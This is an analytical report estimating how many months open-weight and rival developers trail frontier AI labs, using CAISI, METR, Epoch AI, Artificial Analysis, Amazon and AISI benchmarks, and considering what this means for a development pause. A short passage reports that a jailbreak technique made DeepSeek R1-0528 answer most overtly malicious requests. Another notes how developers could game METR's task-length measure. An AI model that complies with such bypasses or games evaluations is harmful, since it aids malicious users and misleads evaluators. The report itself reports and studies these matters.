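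The factor of 14 applies to a single task, not to the score on a whole test. On the cyber test, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. Any test includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can, which narrows the gap between their scores.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. Faulty third-party hosting, one of the biases in the threshold analysis, therefore can't explain the eight-month lag.

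### Objections to the choice of tests

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three of the nine tests account for the large difference in overall scores, and they see problems with each:

- CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically.
- PortBench is private to CAISI.
- CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

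CAISI's weighting supports their point about the influence of these tests. It weights all domains equally, and all tests equally within a domain. The cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 are the only tests in their respective domains, so each carries a fifth of the total weight. PortBench carries a tenth, which brings the three to half of the total. The three mathematics tests share only a fifth.

CAISI had already stated in its evaluation that it committed to the set of tests before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. It is still debatable whether abstract puzzles deserve as much weight as all of software engineering. A different weighting, also fixed in advance, could have produced a shorter lag.

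Keeping PortBench secret prevents developers from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on PortBench. Since which of these two closed frontier models scores higher depends on the test, a follower's low PortBench score may partly reflect weakness in the particular skill PortBench measures rather than in general ability.

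Brand and Lambert also object to the simple tools that CAISI gave the models. The models did the coding tasks with basic command-line access and a fixed limit on text, not in a full coding program such as Claude Code, which is the kind of tool developers train their models to use. This probably lowered every model's scores, but it isn't obvious which models' scores it lowered most. Brand, however, thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones in practice than Lambert does.

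The instructions given to a model can also affect its score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and without it the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator that skips this kind of preparation will make a follower look further behind than it is.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6 and about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's July tests left out ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had one of its weakest results, and added a second cyber test, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six is not clear evidence that followers were catching up.

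CAISI's results for both models are closer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a lag of 8.5 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6.9 for GLM-5.2, than to the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 2.2 and 3.4. CAISI and Epoch AI use similar statistics and some of the same tests, but their agreement still makes a lag of six to eight months more believable for these two models than one of two or three.

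### Time horizons of open-weight models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. Many of the tasks are private. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

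In June 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. METR's published data allow a lag to be calculated for each model, counted from the first closed model with a longer time horizon. The last row uses a later METR result.

| Open-weight model | Time horizon | First closed model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 2.2 minutes | GPT-4 | 14.8 months |
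| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5.2 minutes | GPT-4 | 18.2 months |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 18.5 minutes | o1-preview | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 26.9 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 3.0 months |
| DeepSeek R1, revised (May 2025) | 31.2 minutes | o1 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Just under an hour | o3 | 6.7 months |

As on the ECI, small differences between models can change these lags a lot. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had a horizon only 15 seconds shorter than DeepSeek V3's. Treating the two as equal raises DeepSeek V3's lag from 3.4 months to 6.2. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI dates to 6 November 2025, was roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counting from that model's release gives a lag of 8.4 months.

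The uncertainty in each measurement is larger still. METR's 95% interval for the revised R1's time horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes. Even if the closed models' horizons are exactly right, the lag could be anywhere from 1.4 to 11.2 months. The lag also depends on how reliable a model is required to be. Measured by the length of task a model should complete 80% of the time, the revised R1 was 8.5 months behind instead of 5.7.

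METR spent only about one working day preparing each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so more effort might have raised their scores. The lag grew after R1, which fits the trend in the threshold analysis but doesn't independently confirm it, because METR's time horizons are one of the eight private benchmarks that analysis used.

The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, and the latest open-weight model in it is Kimi K2 Thinking. Over the next six months, METR added eight closed models and no open-weight ones. METR has limited capacity, and to test an open-weight model it also has to find a reliable hosting company that will not store its private tasks. When it moved to a larger set of tasks in January, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models. One reason it left models out was that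 they had been far from the frontier at release, which is more often true of followers.

The measurements were also becoming less useful for the most capable models. METR warned in May that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure.

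A held-out test rules out memorised answers, but a developer that knows what kind of work the test contains can still train for it. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most were security challenges and machine-learning work, both of which developers already train for. Moonshot or DeepSeek could raise a model's time horizon by collecting many similar tasks and training on them. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would noticeably change the result.

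### The unreleased lead

Every lag so far starts on the day a leading lab announced or released a model. The lab had the capability earlier, because after training a model it runs tests, adds safeguards and prepares to serve the model to customers. Staff may already be using the model during this time. The unreleased lead is the gap between a lab's best internal model and its best public one.

| Model | Earlier date | Public release | Interval |
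|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 218 days |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Anthropic staff had access by 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 105 days |

The GPT-4 interval comes from Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic never put Mythos on general sale. It gave selected organisations access on 7 April 2026, 42 days after its own staff got it, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to Fable 5's score of 160 at the time. It also notes that the version staff used in February may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training finished in mid-February, which makes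 the interval 114 days.

These intervals lengthen the lag only to the extent that followers don't have similar ones:

lag in capability = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 148 days after Fable 5 came out. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, adds 105 days and makes the lag 253 days. Moonshot had been selling access to its model for 12 days before it released the weights, which reduces the lag to 241 days, or about eight months. If Moonshot had also kept the finished model for 105 days before publishing the weights, the two companies' delays would cancel and the lag would again be 148 days.

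Moonshot's public dates show how long it waited between offering a model through its own service and publishing the weights, but not how long it had the model before first selling access. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. A shortage like that could lead a follower to delay a release, so outsiders can't assume that a follower's newest public model is its best.

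Leading labs probably wait longer on average than followers before releasing a finished model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that American labs test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the lag. It also suggests that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. Both companies had released models of those generations by October. That fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, since the models may still have been in training in July.

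If leaders do wait longer, every lag based on release dates is too short, whichever test it uses. This error adds to the one from public benchmarks, which affects the follower's score rather than the leader's date. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. If OpenAI had GPT-5 for 105 days before releasing it, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro at once, the lag in capability was about eleven and a half months. DeepSeek must have needed some time to prepare its release, so if the 105 days is right, the real lag was shorter than that.

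A constant delay before release would lengthen every lag equally and leave the trend unchanged. Cloutier and colleagues use the GPT-4 case to argue that long delays are not new and so can't explain why catch-up times have fallen. The three cases suggest that leaders' delays have become shorter, from 218 days to a little over 100. If so, the actual lag has shrunk more since 2023 than release dates show, unless followers' own delays have shrunk as much.

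## How quickly individual developers caught up, from DeepSeek to Amazon

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, was an early open-weight model to come close to the frontier. A year earlier, Llama 2 70B had scored 39.9 on the combined scale that Cloutier and colleagues use for models of that period, about half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. Raschka puts it 71 days behind on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, on 13 May.

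Meta then fell behind, and Chinese developers set every new open-weight record on the ECI from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 227 days after GPT-4o came out. Cloutier and colleagues treat V3 as the model that matched GPT-4o, though it scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. The lag of 7.5 months falls between the 3.4 months measured with the ECI and the 9.8 months that yaroslavvb found. V3 did not reason at length before answering, and OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models with o1-preview that September.

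OpenAI had explained that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it spent longer thinking. The company hid the raw reasoning from users and did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek worked out its own recipe and published it with R1's weights on 20 January 2025.

According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks each one. Training strengthens the answers that did better than the group's average and weakens the others. If r is the reward for an answer, its weight in training is:

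A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. It also needs answers that a program can check.

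DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to reason at greater length without being told to. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, ran the reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, which customers could use from 17 December.

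In competition mathematics, DeepSeek was about a month behind. Raschka's figure of 130 days is a better estimate of its lag in general ability, and is also how long DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's first public demonstration of the technique. DeepSeek may have started work on reasoning before that demonstration, so the figure doesn't show how long the copying took.

R1 did not reproduce the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

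### What the cost figure leaves out

News coverage of R1 often gave its training cost as about $5.6 million, a figure from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

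Both numbers cover only the final training. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The numbers also omit salaries and the price of buying the chips, since DeepSeek assumed a rental price instead. A developer might manage with something like $6 million of computing if it followed the published method, but would need far more if it had to discover the method itself.

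Even so, V3's final training run was small. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it calls speculative. For a pause, the cost of repeating a known method matters more than the cost of finding it, because developers outside the pause would start from what the leaders and other followers had already published.

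A model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily cheap to run. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1, released on 21 August 2025, was the best of the three, and the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI's announcement quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but it does not give a lag in months.

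CAISI published more detailed scores that December, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table below averages them within two groups. The agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are CVE-Bench and Cybench for cybersecurity and SWE-Bench Verified for software engineering. The other five tests consist of questions about science, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Release | Agentic tests | Knowledge and mathematics |
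|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 23% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 39% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | 87% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 67% | 90% |

These scores put limits on the lag. V3.1 came out 91 days after Claude Opus 4 and scored higher on knowledge and mathematics but 16 points lower on the agentic tests, so it was more than three months behind in agentic work. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 168 days after Opus 4 and was still 11 points short of it on those tests, so Moonshot was at least five and a half months behind in agentic work. But its model had passed Opus 4 on the question tests and was three points below GPT-5, which was then three months old.

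CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's own scores are slightly more favorable than that description. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and gained about seven points on both mathematics tests. Only Cybench showed no improvement, with both models scoring 40%.

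DeepSeek improved quickly on agentic tasks. Its average score on them rose by 21 points in the seven months from R1 to V3.1, and most of that gain came with R1-0528 in May. Its knowledge and mathematics scores rose by eight points over the same period, all of it by May.

CAISI also found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Two models with equal capability scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they help a malicious user, even before anyone retrains the weights.

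### Whether the lag shrank after R1

Epoch AI's September 2026 data make it possible to calculate the lag for R1 and for each open-weight model that later set a new record, though these figures do not account for uncertainty.

| Open-weight record | ECI | First closed model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 139.72 | o1 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 141.97 | o1 | 162 days |
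| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.77 | o3 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp (September 2025) | 144.99 | o3 | 166 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.11 | o3 | 204 days |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.47 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.22 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 150.85 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
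| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

The lag was smallest for R1 and widened to seven and a half months by the end of 2025. It has since fallen unevenly, but Kimi K3's lag was still almost four times R1's.

R1's 34-day lag is partly due to luck. Its score falls about halfway between those of o1-mini and o1, which OpenAI released three months apart. If the frontier had risen steadily between those two releases, it would have reached R1's level 81 days before R1 came out. The same calculation gives Kimi K3 a lag of 148 days. R1 has the shortest lag in the table by either method, but its margin is smaller with this one.

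DeepSeek V3.1 is missing from the table because it did not set a record. It scored 138.53 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data to December 2025, just under R1's 139.33, although it beat R1 on seven of CAISI's eight tests. The 90% interval for V3.1's score was almost eight points wide, so the ECI is a poor guide to this model.

On the Progress Index, the lag at release shrank from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dborin's analysis of 18 Artificial Analysis metrics offers a likely explanation for why indexes disagree about whether followers are catching up. The average lag of open models across those metrics stayed almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other metrics it rose moderately. An index that gives coding a lot of weight will therefore show followers catching up, while a broader one may not.

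It is therefore safe to say that the lag in coding has shrunk since R1, but doubtful that the lag in general capability has. The evidence that the lag has shrunk since late 2025 is stronger, because the ECI also shows a fall.

### Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026

Several Chinese developers were close together by the spring of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 in the lead with 60 points, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and the electronics company Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, both with 54. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI estimated was eight months behind the frontier, scored 52, so DeepSeek was no longer the nearest follower. If Moonshot alone had joined a pause that April, Xiaomi would have been just as close to the lead on this index.

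Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model drew attention partly because its 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) made it nearly twice as large as DeepSeek V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with estimates of a six- to 12-month US lead that had reassured American companies and policymakers.

Whether the headline was right depends on the skill. The Decoder reports that users of Arena's front-end coding comparison rated Kimi K3 at 1,679 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,631. By the Elo formula used in chess, Kimi K3 should win about 57% of the votes between them, so Moonshot had no lag in front-end coding. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, however, Kimi K3 got about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90%. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also places Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 at writing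 efficient low-level code for AI chips, a skill that helps developers build the next model.

Estimates of Kimi K3's general lag vary for a different reason:

| Index | Kimi K3's lag | How the count works |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | From the closed models just above and just below it |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months | To the release of the weights |
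| ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months | From the closed models just above and just below it |

Both Artificial Analysis indices draw on the company's tests, so the choice of formula accounts for much of the difference between one and a half months and three. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and agentic and short coding tasks made up 58% of the weight in July. The Progress Index is an estimate based on item response theory, like the ECI, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. A smaller part of the difference comes from dates. Raschka's 95 days run from the release of GPT-5.5 to 27 July, the date Moonshot had promised for the release of its model's weights. If the count ended at Moonshot's announcement of the model instead, the lag would be 84 days.

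It is also unclear whether Kimi K3 broke the earlier trend. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that the model's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line, and thinks a model of that size would have been expected to do about this well. But Epoch AI's score for the model rose from a preliminary 155.53 to 157.33 by September. That increase equals nearly two months of progress at the recent pace of open-weight models, about 12 points a year, so on the later figure Moonshot was somewhat ahead of the trend.

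The next two Chinese models are harder to place because the ECI data end in early August. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 21 August, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Willison reported that Moonshot's own results showed Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of every closed model except Opus 5.5.

Amazon tested both models in December to compare them with its own model, Ergo. Two of the columns below show results on tests drawn from Amazon's internal work, and Amazon keeps the data from that work out of training.

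| Model | DeepSWE (public) | AI SWE (held out) | Ultra Long Horizon (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Amazon Ergo | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 60.1 | 40.8 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
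| Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 28.1 | 1.2 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on two of the 12 tests that Amazon reports, and GPT-6 Astra on five. On the held-out tests, which it could not have trained for, it was clearly behind both but ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out 160 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so Moonshot was probably less than five and a half months behind even on those tests. Amazon did not test the closed models released between May and the autumn, so its results cannot narrow the range further.

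GLM-5.3 was about level with GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE and slightly ahead on the longest tasks. Z.ai released it no more than 120 days after GPT-5.5, so its lag on those two tests was four months at most. It scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.5 on AI SWE.

### xAI, Meta, Mistral and Amazon

The lag between second-tier developers and the leaders varies. The lags below come from Epoch AI's September data and are counted the same way as those for the open-weight records.

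| Developer | Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 (April 2025) | 3.7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2.8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (February 2026) | 3.0 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 6.9 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 6.8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 4.6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | 6.9 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | 3.5 months |
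| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | 7.8 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 16.3 months |

Until early 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was closer to the frontier than most Chinese developers. Grok 4 scored only 0.15 points below o3. If the two scores count as equal, the lag falls from 2.8 months to one month. Grok 4.5 was much further behind, but Grok 4.6 may have closed much of the gap. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that in August it tied on an Artificial Analysis index of agentic work with a model Anthropic had released less than a month earlier.

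Musk's assessments suggest a lag of about two months. On 14 September he rated Grok 4.7 roughly equal to Claude Opus 5, which was then 52 days old, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable. In November he admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 could pass it within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). His admission is more credible than his prediction because he has an interest in making xAI look close to the leading labs.

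Musk had expected Grok 4.8 to finish training in mid-September, but xAI still hadn't released it on 10 November. If training finished on schedule, xAI had kept the finished model unreleased for eight weeks, which would partly offset the advantage that the leading labs have in their own unreleased models.

Meta's record shows that a rich company can quickly shorten a long lag. Epoch AI's data contain no new Meta model for a year after Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. On the day before Muse Spark came out, Meta's best model was at a level that OpenAI had passed almost 19 months earlier. Muse Spark cut that lag to under five months. Someone planning a pause in March 2026 would have been badly wrong to assume that Meta needed 19 months to reach the frontier as it stood then. On the September scores, Muse Spark 1.1 passed Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in November 2025, within eight months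 of that model's release.

Mistral, by contrast, fell steadily behind until the spring of 2026. But Mistral Medium 3.5 is a mid-sized model, so its 16-month lag overstates how far the company was behind the frontier. In Amazon's comparison, the later Mistral Large 4 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on six of 12 tests and loses on the other six. Opus 4.8 was six months old when Amazon published the results.

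Amazon was far behind in December 2024, when its Nova Pro scored lower on the ECI than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier. Two years later, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. Raschka matches Ergo to Claude Fable 5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the newer Fable 5.1. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's held-out tests, but Amazon wrote those tests around its own kinds of work, so they may suit a model it developed for that work. Kimi won eight of the nine public tests in the same comparison.

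### How far the three leaders trail one another

The next table shows how long each rival took to match a model that set the record. It again uses Epoch AI's September scores, and a match means an equal or higher score. "Not yet" means the rival had not matched the model by 2 August 2026.

| Record model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Set it | 165 days | 200 days | 130 days (DeepSeek R1) |
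| o1 (December 2024) | Set it | 156 days | 104 days | 220 days (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| o3 (April 2025) | Set it | 222 days | 216 days | 286 days (Kimi K2.5) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Set it | 182 days | 103 days | 243 days (GLM-5.1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 23 days | 79 days | Set it | 240 days (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Set it | 126 days | Not yet (234 days) | 217 days (Kimi K3) |
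| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Set it | 47 days | Not yet (101 days) | Not yet (101 days) |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Not yet (54 days) | Set it | Not yet (54 days) | Not yet (54 days) |

By this measure, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model before Anthropic or Google did, which helps explain the shock R1 caused. That was an exception, as open-weight developers took seven to nine and a half months to match each record from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro. These times are longer than the lags at release because they start from the best model of the day, as a pause would. They show no clear trend after R1.

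Anthropic took between two and a half and seven months to match the records set between September 2024 and December 2025, and less than two months to match GPT-5.5 Pro. Several of the longer waits come from very small differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points less than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 less than GPT-5.2 Pro. Counting those scores as matches would cut the wait from 182 days to 109 for GPT-5 and from 126 to 56 for GPT-5.2 Pro. On that basis, Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI's records fell from about five months in early 2025 to less than two in 2026.

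Frequent releases help keep the leaders close together, because a leader rarely stays ahead long after its rival's next release. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that since reliable agents arrived in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average. The average was 120 days in the reasoning period before that and 213 days in the years up to 2024.

Google had the most uneven record. It set the frontier in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro but fell well behind over the next eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found in July 2026 that Google trailed Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI and Anthropic were on nearly the same path.

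### What one absent American lab costs

Suppose Anthropic had led a pause from 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and every developer but one had joined. How long the holdout took to catch up would have depended heavily on which developer it was. The last column estimates this time using each developer's backward-looking lag on that day.

| Only developer outside | Its best public model | ECI | Estimated time |
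|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 37 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 133 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 217 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.33 | 217 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.90 | 217 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.55 | 217 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 240 days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.24 | 343 days |

If all the American developers had joined a pause and all the Chinese ones had stayed out, the estimate would have been 133 days, which was Moonshot's lag. If only OpenAI had stayed out, it would have been 37 days. Even that is generous, because the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 differ by less than a point and their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. OpenAI could already have caught up, and it probably had stronger unreleased models.

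The result depends on which American lab stays out of the pause. The pause would have had more time if Google, Meta or xAI had been the only lab outside it than if Moonshot had been. The result also depends on the date. Two weeks later, DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731, which cut its lag from nearly a year to 7.6 months, and on 2 August Qwen 3.8 Max cut Alibaba's lag to less than five months. By then, persuading only Moonshot to join would have added no time, because Moonshot's lag and Alibaba's were both measured from models that OpenAI had released on 5 March.

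By October the order had changed on the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any OpenAI or Google model. Judged by that index alone, a pause would then have been shorter without Moonshot than without OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra still beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on seven of Amazon's 12 tests, including all three held-out ones, so OpenAI was probably closer to the leader than Moonshot was on work that neither company had trained for.

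## Cyber capability tests and what withholding a model has bought

Companies propose pauses because they worry about particular things a model could do, such as helping someone break into a computer network. General indices average such a skill with many harmless ones. A criminal will use whichever available model is best at hacking, so the relevant lag is the time until the first other developer has a model with that skill. That developer may not be the closest follower on the general indices.

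Developers can also deliberately change their lag in a single skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks specifically to train it to find security flaws. Moonshot, by contrast, said it cut hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

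### The British estimate of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Part of the evidence came from narrow tasks that each test a single skill. To allow comparison with older models, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

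The rest of the evidence came from cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps without help.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
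| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | About 7 months or more |

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months. Its earlier, unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Both ends of the four-to-seven-month range come from GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and did not lead in cyber even then. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore at least seven months.

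AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. A real attack requires both the skill and the plan, so the longer lag is probably closer to the one that matters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones.

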